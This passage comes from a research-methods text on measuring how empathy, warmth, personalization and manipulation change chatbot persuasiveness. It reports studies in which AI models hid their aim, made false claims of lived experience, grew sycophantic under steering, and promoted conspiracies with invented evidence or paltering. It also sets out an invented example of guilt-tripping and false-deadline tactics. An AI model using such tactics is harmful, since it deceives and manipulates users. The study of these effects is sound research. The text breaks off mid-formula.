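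When the researchers added length and reading ease to their model, the interaction stayed significant (p = 0.031), but the separate losses from warmth and from contextualization did not. This adjustment can't show whether length and reading ease caused the differences in persuasion, because both changed together with the features. Comparing the four versions is more helpful, because reading ease rises steadily from the plain assistant to the combined one, while persuasion falls and then partly recovers. Easier text could explain some of the difference between two versions, but probably not the recovery.

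Contextualization also made the neutral assistant seem 0.49 points warmer, over 40% of the 1.13-point increase from the greetings, praise and emojis. Users therefore perceived some warmth in the version meant to have contextualization alone. They also rated the plain assistant's warmth slightly above the middle of the scale. The researchers think that people already found it warm enough and disliked the added warmth.

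This kind of warmth is also quite different from an empathetic response policy. The assistant didn't respond to anyone's feelings, and few people have strong feelings about an imaginary flood barrier. Praise for a question is closer to mild flattery than to empathy. An emoji after a sentence about flood risk might make an assistant look unserious, but a sympathetic remark to someone whose home had flooded would not.

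The contextualization conditions also changed more than one thing at once. The researchers told participants that the assistant would use their field of study, occupation and hobbies, and the assistant then announced that it was doing so. In Hawkins and colleagues' scheme, this adds a claim of customization to the contextualization. Participants may have disliked the announcement rather than the analogies. Testing the same analogies without the announcement would show which of the two reduced persuasion.

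The experiment did not vary manipulation, because all four assistants concealed their aim. Participants never learned what that aim was, even after the experiment. The results therefore show only how a warm or contextualized manner changed the effect of an assistant that was hiding its aim, not whether such a manner makes manipulation more effective. The invented scenario also had no correct answer, so nobody can say whether the people who changed their decision made a mistake.

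### Five levels of relationship-seeking

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested five levels of what they call relationship-seeking behaviour, which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, and signs that the chatbot is invested in the user. Testing several levels can show whether a little warmth works differently from a lot, which comparing only a warm and a neutral assistant can't. In this longitudinal experiment, memory also made the chatbot seem more like a friend.

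They didn't rely on instructions to set the level. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Kirk and colleagues trained a steering vector, a fixed list *v* that they could add to the activations at one layer of the model:

steered activations = original activations + *λ* × *v*

The training data were pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one distant. Training adjusted *v* so that adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the distant one more likely. The multiplier *λ* sets how much of *v* is added or subtracted. The experiment used Llama-3.1-70B with *λ* values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged.

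Steering makes it harder for participants in long experiments to undo their own treatment, for example by telling a formal chatbot to talk like a close friend. In simulated tests of such requests, the style of prompted models shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while that of strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25. The unsteered model also changed its style, so the main analysis compares positive steering doses with negative ones.

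Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults, who talked with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five doses, to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations, and to either emotional topics or debates about UK policy. This made 20 combinations, with about 100 people in each.

On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.40 points more engaging and 5.44 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful. Their appeal peaked at a dose of 0.5 and was lower at the full dose. Personalization added little, as in the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues. Memory had no significant effect on any of these three ratings, even though participants clearly noticed it.

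The relationship-seeking versions' advantage in engagement also shrank over time, from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Meanwhile, participants were sadder each week that their conversations were over, especially with relationship-seeking versions. A test with one conversation would have overestimated these versions' appeal and missed the growing attachment.

The published outcome closest to persuasion is reliance, which combines wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and having used its information or advice. Relationship-seeking raised reliance by 2.71 points and emotional topics raised it by 8.61, so the topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's manner did.

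Kirk and colleagues also ran weekly persuasion tasks, including discussions of moral dilemmas and of whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity, but left those results for a separate paper. So far they have reported on liking, attachment and reliance, but not on whether participants changed their minds.

### What each design can show

*Personalized to Persuade* measures changes in belief while keeping the arguments fixed, so it can test whether a particular warm style and a particular form of contextualization change how persuasive the same arguments are. It can't show how the effect depends on the amount of warmth, or whether it would last beyond one conversation.

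The result of comparing two doses depends on which doses the researchers choose. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, raising the dose from 0 to 0.5 made the chatbot more appealing, but raising it from 0.5 to 1 made it less so. Two teams could therefore each compare a "warm" chatbot with a "less warm" one and reach opposite conclusions. If persuasion followed a similar curve, the loss from warmth in the flood-barrier experiment might have occurred only because the researchers went past the most persuasive dose. The persuasion results from the four-week trial could test this.

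Those results would need to show the effect of memory at each dose. Most of the published comparisons average the effect of memory over the five doses, which could conceal opposite effects at different doses. For ratings that participants gave repeatedly, the statistical model lets the effect of memory change with the dose only in a straight line, so it could miss memory helping a moderately friendly chatbot but harming a cold or effusive one.

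In both experiments, users also didn't perceive warmth and personalization separately, even though researchers assigned them separately. Contextualization made the neutral assistant seem warmer. In the four-week trial, relationship-seeking made a chatbot without memory seem more personalized by 13.2 points out of 100, roughly a quarter of the increase of about 51 points from real memory.

The longer trial had less control over content. The model's sycophancy scores rose from 36.9% to 88.6% as the dose increased, across a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. Memory gave the chatbot information about itself as well as the user, because the stored summaries included what it had said about its own identity. A relationship-seeking chatbot with memory could therefore keep its persona consistent, while one without it might describe a different life every day.

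These false claims of lived experience are deceptive, so deception probably increased along with warmth in the four-week trial. The flood-barrier assistants, by contrast, were equally deceptive in all four versions. If the more relationship-seeking versions in the trial turn out to be more persuasive, their friendliness, their false claims or both could be the cause.

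## Controls and text edits that isolate one property of a conversation

All four assistants in the flood-barrier experiment used the same counterarguments, so none could persuade people with better arguments. But contextualization made the answers longer, and it made the neutral assistant seem warmer. Each control rules out one rival explanation, so researchers usually need several. They can also edit the text or adjust statistically for its other properties. Both methods are harder to use in a conversation than in a single message, because users reply.

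### The same arguments in every version

Researchers can write a fixed bank of arguments in advance and let the chatbot vary only how it presents them, so that a change of tone doesn't change the content. *Mental Health Chatbots*, by Moshirpour, Moshirpour and Sun, proposes a study that would script the chatbot's turns for this reason. An empathetic version and a neutral one would suggest the same coping strategies, such as a grounding exercise, but only the empathetic one would acknowledge and validate the user's feelings. Any difference in how users responded to the two versions could not then be due to better advice.

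The weakness of this control is that the chatbot can't make full use of what people tell it. Suppose sympathy gets Maria to admit that handling a stool sample disgusts her, but the bank contains only arguments about early detection. The experiment would then miss any persuasive effect that sympathy has by drawing out her real objection. Adding replies to common objections to the bank would help, but the two versions of the chatbot might then use different arguments, so researchers would need to record which ones each used.

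### Filler of the same length

Researchers can make a non-empathetic version of a chatbot's reply by deleting the sympathetic phrases. *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, a study of medical chatbots, kept the medical information and removed expressions of acknowledgement, reassurance and care. Unless researchers replace the deleted phrases with other text, the empathetic version is also longer, so users may be responding to the length or the apparent effort rather than the empathy.

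Using neutral filler of the same length removes this explanation. In the reply to Maria, for example, "The kit comes in a small box with a sheet of instructions" can replace "It makes sense to be scared of what a test might find" because both have twelve words.

But filler can also affect persuasion. The sentence about the kit might make the test sound easy, which is a small argument for taking it. Filler can also weaken an argument. *Personalized to Persuade* cites research on the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information reduces the impact of relevant information. If filler weakens the argument, the version with sympathy will seem more persuasive by comparison, even if sympathy has no effect. A third version with neither sympathy nor filler would show whether this is happening.

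Texts of the same length can also differ in other ways. *Can Text Messages Increase Empathy and Prosocial Behavior?* describes 42 text messages, half of them meant to increase empathy. Raters scored each message on a scale from 1 (about the self) to 5 (about other people), and the researchers used these scores to sort the messages.

| Average for each set | High empathy | Low empathy |
|---|---:|---:|
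| Characters | 110.18 | 110.46 |
| Self (1) to other people (5) | 4.46 | 1.83 |
| Logical (1) to emotional (5) | 3.36 | 2.67 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 4.76 | 6.18 |

The messages were almost identical in length, but the high-empathy ones were easier to read by more than a school grade. If they worked better, simpler language could be part of the reason.

Adjusting for length after the experiment is less reliable than matching it beforehand. *When ELIZA meets therapists*, which compares replies by ChatGPT and by human therapists, found medium to large differences in qualities such as empathy. After adjustment for length and for the number of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, the difference in empathy was only 0.25 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.73 to 1.18, which is compatible with no difference and with a very large one. The adjustment made all the estimates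 less precise, so the smaller difference doesn't show that length explained the original result.

Making a reply more empathetic may also add things other than length. *Empathetic responses by AI legal assistants and user over-disclosure* gave people one of three replies to a consumer dispute, with the same facts and legal advice. The least empathetic reply had 318 words and the most empathetic had 346, a fairly small gap, but the most empathetic also invited users to continue their story. The study measured how much people disclosed, and such an invitation could affect that without any empathy.

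### Somebody else's profile

A model that receives a profile may write differently even if the profile contains nothing useful. Kelley and Riedl, for example, found that profiles made replies more validating. Researchers can account for this by giving the control group's chatbot another participant's profile. Both groups' chatbots then have personal data and instructions to use it, but only one group's data is correct. If researchers use each profile for its owner in one group and for a stranger in the other, both groups' chatbots also work from the same set of profiles.

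A message tailored to the wrong profile can be less persuasive than a generic one, as in the first charity experiment by Caffier and colleagues, so researchers also need a generic version for comparison. Caffier and colleagues suggest that readers find a message less relevant when they notice it addresses somebody else. The problem may be worse in a conversation, because a user can object that, for example, she isn't a teacher, and the chatbot then has to apologize or change course.

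The comparison also depends on how wrong the profile is. Two randomly chosen participants may share an age group, a party and an education level, so another participant's profile is often partly right. A deliberately opposite profile avoids this overlap, but its errors are more extreme than a real system's would be.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses all three versions to test sycophancy in language models. The models answer items from a set of 3,298 with no user identity, a matched identity or a mismatched one. In other conditions, a conversation of about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) comes first. One of these conversations is about science and technology and reveals no identity, so it serves as filler that shows the effect of a long context alone. Without that condition, researchers might attribute an effect of the longer text to the chatbot's memory of the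 user.

### Profiles collected from everyone

Describing yourself can affect your opinions before any chatbot uses the description. Dalmiere and colleagues, for instance, asked participants to name an important value and explain why it mattered to them. Someone who has just written about fairness may respond differently to an argument about taxes. If only the personalized group filled in the questionnaire, researchers couldn't separate the effect of answering it from the effect of personalization. They should therefore collect profiles from everyone and give the chatbot only a randomly selected subset. Dalmiere and colleagues collected profiles from everyone, but all their models used them.

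This control could also make the experiment underestimate how different personalized and generic chatbots seem to people who never filled in a form. People who have just answered questions about themselves may expect a tailored reply and mistake a generic text for one.

In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset for four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their views. Before the third, the experimenter announced that the chatbot would start using headset readings of their pulse and pupils. Participants wore the headset throughout, so discomfort from wearing it is not an obvious explanation for a change after the announcement. But everyone's first two conversations came before the announcement, so practice or tiredness could also explain a change. Reversing the order would not work, because participants couldn't forget the announcement. Telling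 a random half of participants at the start would avoid the problem.

Researchers can vary other things that participants believe about a chatbot in the same way. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* had 955 people talk with a model that used facts and evidence to argue against a conspiracy theory or other unfounded belief they held. The researchers randomly described the model as an AI tool or a human expert, and also varied whether its tone was human-like. Participants became less confident in their beliefs, and the drop did not differ significantly between the versions.

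### Checking that only one property changed

Participants can report what they noticed about a chatbot, and independent raters can judge the text. Both checks are useful because one can fail when the other does not.

*Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (2025) shows how asking participants to rate empathy can prevent a result from being wrongly attributed to it. People talked with an empathetic or non-empathetic robot or chatbot, then said how many hours they would volunteer. They offered an average of 4.6 hours after the empathetic chatbot and 3.0 after the non-empathetic one. But participants rated the empathetic chatbot slightly lower for empathy (24.1 against 24.8), and they also rated the empathetic robot lower than the non-empathetic one. The difference in hours may have been due to chance, and it probably didn't arise because people found the chatbot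 more empathetic.

Even if a participant check fails, the versions may still differ. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, had 13 people use three versions of an exercise coach over six weeks. The versions had the same talking points and used personal data in the same way, but differed in empathy. Participants struggled to tell them apart, yet the more empathetic versions were associated with a larger average increase in steps. Li and colleagues conclude that empathy can work without users recognizing it. With 13 people, however, the difference in steps could easily be due to chance. Having other people rate the transcripts would at least show whether the messages differed as intended.

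Raters should be blind to which version a text comes from and to what the researchers expect. Complete blinding is difficult because a sentence such as "I'm so sorry" reveals the version. One solution is to cut the sympathetic sentences and ask raters to guess which version the rest came from. If they guess better than chance, something other than those sentences also changed.

Checks should cover the properties that researchers wanted to keep constant as well as the one they meant to change. In the study proposed by Moshirpour and colleagues, participants would rate whether the chatbot was warm or cold and caring or indifferent, which tests only the intended difference. Ratings of competence and clarity would help find unintended differences. A non-significant difference in such ratings is weak evidence that two versions are equal, particularly in a small study. It is better to decide in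 advance what range of differences would be too small to matter, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within it.

### Text as a treatment

A chatbot hardly ever writes the same message twice, so researchers usually can't estimate the effect of one exact text the way a medical trial can estimate the effect of one dose given to thousands of people. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, add that knowing this effect would often be useless. For example, a university instructor who wants more students can't copy the most successful course description from another subject. She needs to know which features attract students, such as concrete examples or a direct style.

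Wibisono and Wang separate content, which must stay the same, from style, which can change. In a persuasion experiment, the content might be the arguments and the style might be warmth. Manipulation fits this division less well, because a false promise or an appeal to guilt is part of the argument.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, give a precise definition of the effect of one feature. Let *a* be 1 if a text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let *R* stand for everything else in the text. *Y*(*a*, *R*) is a reader's response to the combination. The isolated causal effect is

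*τ*\* = average of [*Y*(1, *R*) − *Y*(0, *R*)], with *R* drawn from a distribution *P*\*

The average is over readers and the rest of the text. The effect is "isolated" because *P*\* is the same with and without the feature. Researchers have to say which distribution they use, because the effect may depend on it.

For example, suppose that sympathy has the following effects on persuasion, in points.

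| Rest of the message | Without sympathy | With sympathy | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Many facts | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Few facts | 4 | 7 | 3 |

A researcher has equal numbers of sympathetic and unsympathetic messages. Sympathy tends to displace facts, so 30% of the sympathetic messages and 70% of the others contain many facts. A simple comparison gives

(0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 7) − (0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4) = 7.6 − 6.8 = 0.8 points

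Lin and colleagues call this the natural effect, because it includes whatever usually accompanies the feature. To isolate sympathy, the researcher has to give the sympathetic messages and the others the same share of messages with many facts. Half of all messages contain many facts, so the isolated effect over the whole collection is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 points. With the share found in the sympathetic messages, it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4 points.

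A researcher who didn't record the number of facts would find 0.8 points and might mistake it for the isolated effect. This is omitted-variable bias, the error caused by leaving out a property related to both the feature and the response.

### How much description is enough?

Nobody can list every property of a text, so researchers usually summarize it with an embedding, a long list of numbers computed by a language model. Lin and colleagues combine a model that predicts readers' responses with weights that give more influence to texts whose combination of properties is rare, such as sympathetic messages with many facts. If the embedding summarizes the text adequately, the estimate is unbiased as long as either the predictive model or the weights are correct.

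A short summary may leave out something important. A very detailed one may reveal whether the feature was present, because a reply that begins "You're not alone in this" is almost certainly sympathetic. The researcher then has no similar unsympathetic texts for comparison. Each text is weighted by 1 divided by the probability of its own version (sympathetic or unsympathetic) given the rest of the text. At a probability of 0.5 the weight is 2, but at 0.01 it is 100, so a few unusual texts can determine the result.

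Lin and colleagues measure how well an estimate would withstand omitted properties with a robustness value:

*RV* = |*τ*| / (*σν*)

Here *τ* is the estimated effect, *σ* the typical error in predicting responses and *ν* the typical size of the weights. With an effect of 2 points, a prediction error of 20 points and weights of 2, the robustness value is 2 / (20 × 2) = 0.05. Researchers must then judge which properties may be missing and estimate two numbers: how strongly those properties could be related to the responses, and how strongly to the weights. If the product of these numbers could exceed 0.05, the true effect might be zero or have the opposite sign, so a larger robustness value is better.

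### Steering and near-counterfactual texts

Adjustment is easier when texts differ little to begin with. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, produce such texts by changing a model's internal features while it writes. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into many separate features, some of which correspond to ideas that people can recognize. The method has four steps:

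1. Find features that distinguish labelled texts, such as civil and uncivil comments at council meetings.
2. Have the model respond to the same text many times, each time adding a different amount to one feature.
3. Measure how strongly each finished response expresses the feature, and discard incoherent ones.
4. Compare the responses with high and low levels of the feature.

The results are near-counterfactuals, texts that resemble what the model would have written if only that feature had been different. Researchers could then randomly assign these texts to readers.

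Steering rarely changes only one property, because related features tend to change together. When Kirk and colleagues steered a model to seek a relationship with the user, it also became much more sycophantic. Feldman and colleagues found that some features barely responded until the steering reached a certain strength and then jumped, while others hardly responded at all.

They therefore adjust for the rest of the text, but their embeddings capture too much detail. The embeddings predicted almost perfectly whether a text had a high or low level of the feature, which left no comparable texts across the two levels. To fix this, they use residualization, which subtracts the part of each number in the embedding that the feature's level predicts, and then adjust for what remains. In simulations with a true average effect of 5, residualization produced much smaller errors than adjusting for the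 full embedding.

The simulations didn't involve human readers, and Feldman and colleagues calculated the outcomes from the residualized embeddings, which favours their method. Residualization can also remove something that researchers need to adjust for. Suppose the warm texts contain 2 facts on average and the plain ones 5. Residualization leaves only each text's distance from its own group's average, so a warm text with 3 facts looks the same as a plain one with 6, because both are one above average. The estimated effect of warmth therefore includes the effect of the three-fact difference.

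Feldman and colleagues' theory allows for systematic differences that remain between the groups after adjustment. They prove a limit on the error, and this limit grows with those differences. Researchers still have to show that the differences are small, for example by counting the facts. Wibisono and Wang describe a related approach by Imai and Nakamura (2026), who estimate effects using the internal representation of the model that generated the texts.

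### Edits need a baseline

Researchers also study models themselves through counterfactual prompting, in which they change one detail of a prompt and see whether the output changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases. When they kept the gender and paraphrased a sentence instead, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases. The two rates did not differ significantly, so the gender-swap result alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

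Any edit changes the wording as well as the detail of interest, and models can be sensitive to wording. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each edit with irrelevant edits that change about as many words. They applied this comparison to an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical decisions. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold (6 tests). With the same comparison, they still found clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

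Kelley and Riedl used a similar baseline when they replaced the user's profile with a description of Washington, DC. Experiments with human participants could create one for the chatbot's instructions by rewording a plain persuasive prompt. Suppose three wordings of the plain prompt move people by 5.0, 5.6 and 6.5 points, and a warm prompt moves them by 7.0. The warm prompt beats the plain average of 5.7 by 1.3 points, but the plain prompts differ by up to 1.5. Recruiting more people would make the estimate for each prompt more precise, but it wouldn't show whether warmth or the particular wording made the difference. To find out, researchers need several wordings of both prompts.

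### When the user answers back

These methods work best for single messages, because in a conversation the first change affects everything that follows. Suppose the chatbot sympathizes with Maria. She then mentions her disgust at the sample, and the chatbot explains how the kit avoids contact. A chatbot that doesn't sympathize might get only "OK" and repeat its point about early detection. By the third turn, the two conversations differ in facts and length as well as sympathy.

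Researchers could script the later turns, but then the chatbot would ignore what Maria said. Her reaction to the sympathy could no longer affect the argument, and that effect may be part of how sympathy persuades. Comparing only the conversations in which users revealed their reasons doesn't solve the problem either. If 60% of users open up to the sympathetic chatbot and 20% to the plain one, the 20% are probably unusually talkative or trusting, so the two groups would no longer be similar.

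Users also affect how much of the treatment they receive. The empathetic exercise coach in the study by Li and colleagues looked for and responded to cues such as self-criticism. A user who never gave such cues would have had nearly the same conversations with either the empathetic or the standard coach.

Randomly assigning whole chatbots shows the effect of a policy of being sympathetic, including everything it leads to. To find the effect of sympathy at a particular moment, a program could decide at random before each message whether to include a sympathetic sentence. Conversations with and without the added sentence would then be alike on average up to that point. But earlier sympathy may still have an effect several turns later, and a chatbot that is kind only now and then may seem strange. According to Wibisono and Wang, Nakamura and Imai have extended their method to sequences of texts,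 to estimate the effects of features and of where they occur. To be used on conversations, such a method would have to account for what the user had said before each message.

### Asking after every message

Ratings collected during a conversation can show when an opinion changed, unlike ratings collected only before and after it. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people to rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 after each message from GPT-5. They sorted 84 of the records into two groups. The ratings of 44 people moved by only about 4 points on average, while those of the other 40 moved by about 44 points, with a large early change followed by a partial return.

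This can help researchers decide where to look, because if most of the movement comes after the first message, sympathy in the fourth can't have caused it. But the two groups may not be two kinds of people, because the sorting method divides any data into as many groups as researchers ask for. Part of the early change could also be the statistical drift that may have affected Eder and colleagues' results, since GPT-5 always argued against the participant's initial leaning.

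A control conversation can measure this drift. For example, Moore and colleagues had some participants rate a claim about social media but discuss whether dogs are better than cats. Ratings changed significantly more among people who discussed the claim itself. However, the reported group sizes imply that the control group had only nine people, which is too few to measure drift precisely.

Moore and colleagues also had a language model label the persuader's use of logic, emotion and authority. Appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion in a group of 32 people (p = 0.048) and in 750 of the earlier debates by Salvi and colleagues (p = 0.031). These appeals were not randomly assigned, so persuaders may have used them more when the other person was already resisting.

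Repeated questions might also affect the answers. People may stick to a number they have just given, or pay more attention because they expect another question. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of participants only at the start and the end.

### Why measuring trust afterwards does not reveal the mechanism

Researchers use mediation analysis to try to show how a treatment works. They divide its effect into an indirect effect, which goes through a mediator such as trust, and a direct effect, which is the rest. They usually calculate the indirect effect by multiplying the treatment's effect on trust by the difference in persuasion associated with each extra point of trust among people who had the same treatment.

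The second number can be misleading. Suppose half the participants are wary of chatbots and half are receptive, but the researcher didn't measure this. Receptive people trust the chatbot more and are also easier to persuade. Suppose also that warmth raises everyone's trust by 1 point, but trust has no effect on persuasion.

| Participant | Chatbot | Trust (1–7) | Opinion change (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
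| Wary | Plain | 3 | 4 |
| Wary | Warm | 4 | 4 |
| Receptive | Plain | 5 | 10 |
| Receptive | Warm | 6 | 10 |

Among people who talked with the same chatbot, 2 more points of trust go with 6 more points of persuasion, or 3 for each point. The analysis therefore produces

- indirect effect through trust: 1 × 3 = 3 points
- total effect of warmth: 7 − 7 = 0 points
- direct effect: 0 − 3 = −3 points

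Warmth neither persuaded people by raising their trust nor put them off in some other way, but a researcher might mistakenly report that it did both.

Randomly assigning the chatbot gives a reliable estimate of its effect on trust. Multiplying that estimate by the association between trust and persuasion shows how much of the persuasion happened through trust only if three further assumptions hold. Nothing unmeasured can cause both trust and persuasion, trust must change before opinion does, and the treatment must not change anything else that affects both. For example, if a warm chatbot also explained things more clearly, people might trust it more and agree with it more because of the clearer explanations.

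Measuring trust before the final opinion would help establish which came first, but it would not address the other assumptions. *Personalized to Persuade*, which measured trust after the decision, cites a 2010 paper by Bullock, Green and Ha, who warn in its title against expecting an easy answer about mechanisms. The fundraising experiment by Genç and colleagues shows why caution makes sense. People who trusted the chatbot more gave more, yet the pessimistic versions lowered trust and tended to raise more money.

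The planned study by Moshirpour and colleagues would test whether feeling validated explains why an empathetic tone makes a chatbot seem empathetic. But one of its validation questions is whether the chatbot understood how the user was feeling, which is nearly the same as asking whether it was empathetic, so the two measures would probably be related whatever the mechanism was.

The treatment's effect on trust is still worth measuring, because if warmth doesn't change anybody's trust, it can't persuade through trust. An average effect of zero is less conclusive, because warmth might raise some people's trust and lower others', as it did with the calm and angry tenants.

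To find out whether trust itself makes a chatbot more persuasive, researchers have to change trust separately from the chatbot's arguments. They might give all participants the same fixed arguments, but tell a random half how accurate the chatbot has been in the past. If that half trusted the chatbot more but agreed with it no more than the other half did, trust would be a less likely explanation for its persuasiveness. If they did agree more, the researchers would still need to check whether the information had also made them read the arguments more carefully.

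## A design that varies manipulation, empathy and personalization separately

Fixed arguments, matched lengths and borrowed profiles each keep only one comparison fair. To learn how manipulation, empathy and personalization interact, researchers have to switch each on and off independently, which takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of a chatbot. The example in this section and all its results are invented.

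Researchers recruit people who are undecided about whether councils should close the streets around schools to through traffic. Each person talks with one of eight chatbots that argue for closing them. All eight draw on the same arguments and write replies of the same length, but they differ in three ways:

- **Manipulation:** the chatbot makes participants feel guilty about children they might injure, and falsely claims that the council will decide tonight.
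- **Empathy:** it acknowledges participants' feelings, such as frustration with detours.
- **Personalization:** it reframes the arguments in terms of the participant's background, using a questionnaire that everyone fills in.

The table shows how far each version moved people towards its side, in points beyond the movement of an active control group.

| Chatbot | Without manipulation | With manipulation | Difference |
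|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Empathetic | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Personalized | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 |
| Empathetic and personalized | 10 | 14 | 4 |

These are realistic sizes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI moved people about 13 points more than an active control did.

The version with all three features beats the plain one by 6 points. Manipulation adds 1 point to a plain chatbot and 4 points to one that is already empathetic and personalized. It adds an average of 2.25 points across the four rows.

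### Dividing up the 6 points

If researchers add the features to the plain chatbot one at a time and credit each with the movement it brings, how many of the 6 points they credit to manipulation depends on the order in which they add the features.

| Order of adding | Manipulation | Empathy | Personalization |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Manipulation, empathy, personalization | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Manipulation, personalization, empathy | 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
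| Empathy, manipulation, personalization | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Empathy, personalization, manipulation | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Personalization, manipulation, empathy | 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Personalization, empathy, manipulation | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 2.33 | 2.58 | 1.08 |

Every row adds up to 6 points. Without misreporting the data, a developer who wanted to play down manipulation could choose an order in which it accounts for 1 point (17% of the total), and a critic could choose one in which it accounts for 4 points (67%).

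Averaging over all six orders gives the Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain among its contributors. The rule treats the features evenly, but it doesn't predict what would happen if a developer changed a particular chatbot. Removing only manipulation from the full version would reduce its effect by 4 points, not 2.33. Removing only empathy would reduce it by 4.5 points, and removing only personalization by 2. These losses add up to 10.5 points, more than the 6 being divided, because part of the effect disappears if any one feature is missing.

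### Three quantities to report

Researchers can report three separate quantities instead of dividing the total. *Y*(*m*, *e*, *p*) is the average movement a chatbot produces, where *m* (manipulation), *e* (empathy) and *p* (personalization) are each 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't.

The total effect of the deployed system compares the full version with the plain one:

*T* = *Y*(1, 1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0, 0) = 14 − 8 = 6 points

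The comparison with the plain chatbot shows how much influence a company adds by releasing the full version instead. The full version's effect is 14 points when measured against the active control, so researchers should report which comparison they used.

The effect of manipulation with the other factors fixed is

*C*(*e*, *p*) = *Y*(1, *e*, *p*) − *Y*(0, *e*, *p*)

*C* has four values, one for each row of the first table. Each is the amount of influence the chatbot would lose if a developer removed the manipulative tactics and changed nothing else. For the full version, *C*(1, 1) = 4, so without the tactics the chatbot would move people by 10 points instead of 14.

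The interaction shows whether another feature makes manipulation more effective. For empathy, it is the average effect of manipulation with empathy minus the average effect without it:

*I* = (3 + 4)/2 − (1 + 1)/2 = 2.5 points

A developer might use this to decide whether a friendlier tone calls for stricter checks on manipulation. The three-way interaction is the amount by which personalization changes the interaction between manipulation and empathy. Without personalization, empathy raises the effect of manipulation by 3 − 1 = 2 points. With personalization, empathy raises it by 4 − 1 = 3 points, so the three-way interaction is 3 − 2 = 1 point.

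A report should avoid the term "main effect" unless it defines it. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, explains that the term can mean either the average effect or the effect in the baseline group. In a regression with interactions, the coefficient can be either one, depending on how the researcher codes the factors. If they are coded 0 and 1, the coefficient for manipulation is 1 point, the effect in the plain chatbot. If they are coded −0.5 and +0.5, it is 2.25 points, the average effect. The flood-barrier experiment had the same ambiguity, since warmth reduced persuasion much less on average than in the assistant without contextualization.

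The average of 2.25 also gives equal weight to four kinds of chatbot that may not be equally common. If 80% of the chatbots people use were empathetic and personalized and the other 20% were plain, the average effect of manipulation would be 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 points.

### Does separating the factors hide the danger?

The main objection to this design is that manipulators work through empathy and personalization. A con artist is kind to a widow so that she will tell him her fears, which he then exploits. A researcher who held kindness constant would measure only the last step and might conclude that the con artist was fairly harmless. Statisticians call this mistake over-control, which means adjusting away part of the effect one wants to measure.

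The objection is correct about studies that test manipulation only in a plain chatbot. In the example, such a study would find an effect of 1 point and miss the 4-point effect in the version that a manipulator would use. But a study can hold empathy fixed without leaving it out. The eight versions include empathetic and personalized chatbots with and without manipulation, and the total effect of 6 points covers all three features together.

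A harder version of the objection is that a model told to manipulate people may be kind and use what it knows about them without being asked. Researchers can test this by adding a group whose chatbot is told to manipulate but is free to choose its own manner. If this chatbot also moved people by 14 points, a malicious operator would gain 6 points over the plain chatbot's 8 by giving the instruction, even though the tactics add only 1 point when the other features are switched off. If it moved people by 16 points, the extra 2 would come from something that the fixed versions prevent, such as expressing sympathy only at well-chosen moments.

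Researchers should therefore report both the total effect and the separate effect of each feature. The total is more relevant to release decisions, and the separate effects show which feature a developer would have to change.

This reply only partly answers the objection, because some sentences belong to two factors at once. "I'd hate for you to regret this later" expresses concern and also puts pressure on the user. The researchers must decide whether to count it as empathy or manipulation, and their decision changes the estimate for each factor, though not the estimate of the total effect.

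A model can also influence people in ways that fall outside whatever definition of manipulation the researchers choose. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Standard GPT-4o, which was allowed to invent evidence, raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory. In another study, the same model had to use only accurate arguments. The share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, but belief still rose by 4.55 points. The model selected suggestive facts and left out context, a practice known as paltering.

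An experiment that defined manipulation as making false claims would have counted most of this as honest persuasion. A broader definition would include paltering, but raters would then have to judge what each message left out, which is much harder than checking what it says.

### How many people each answer requires

The three quantities differ greatly in how many participants they need. Let *N* be the total number of people in the eight groups, and *σ* the standard deviation of opinion change among people who had the same chatbot. The average effect of manipulation compares one half of the participants with the other, so its standard error is

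√(*σ*²/(*N*/2) + *σ*²/(*N*/2)) = 2*σ*/√*N*

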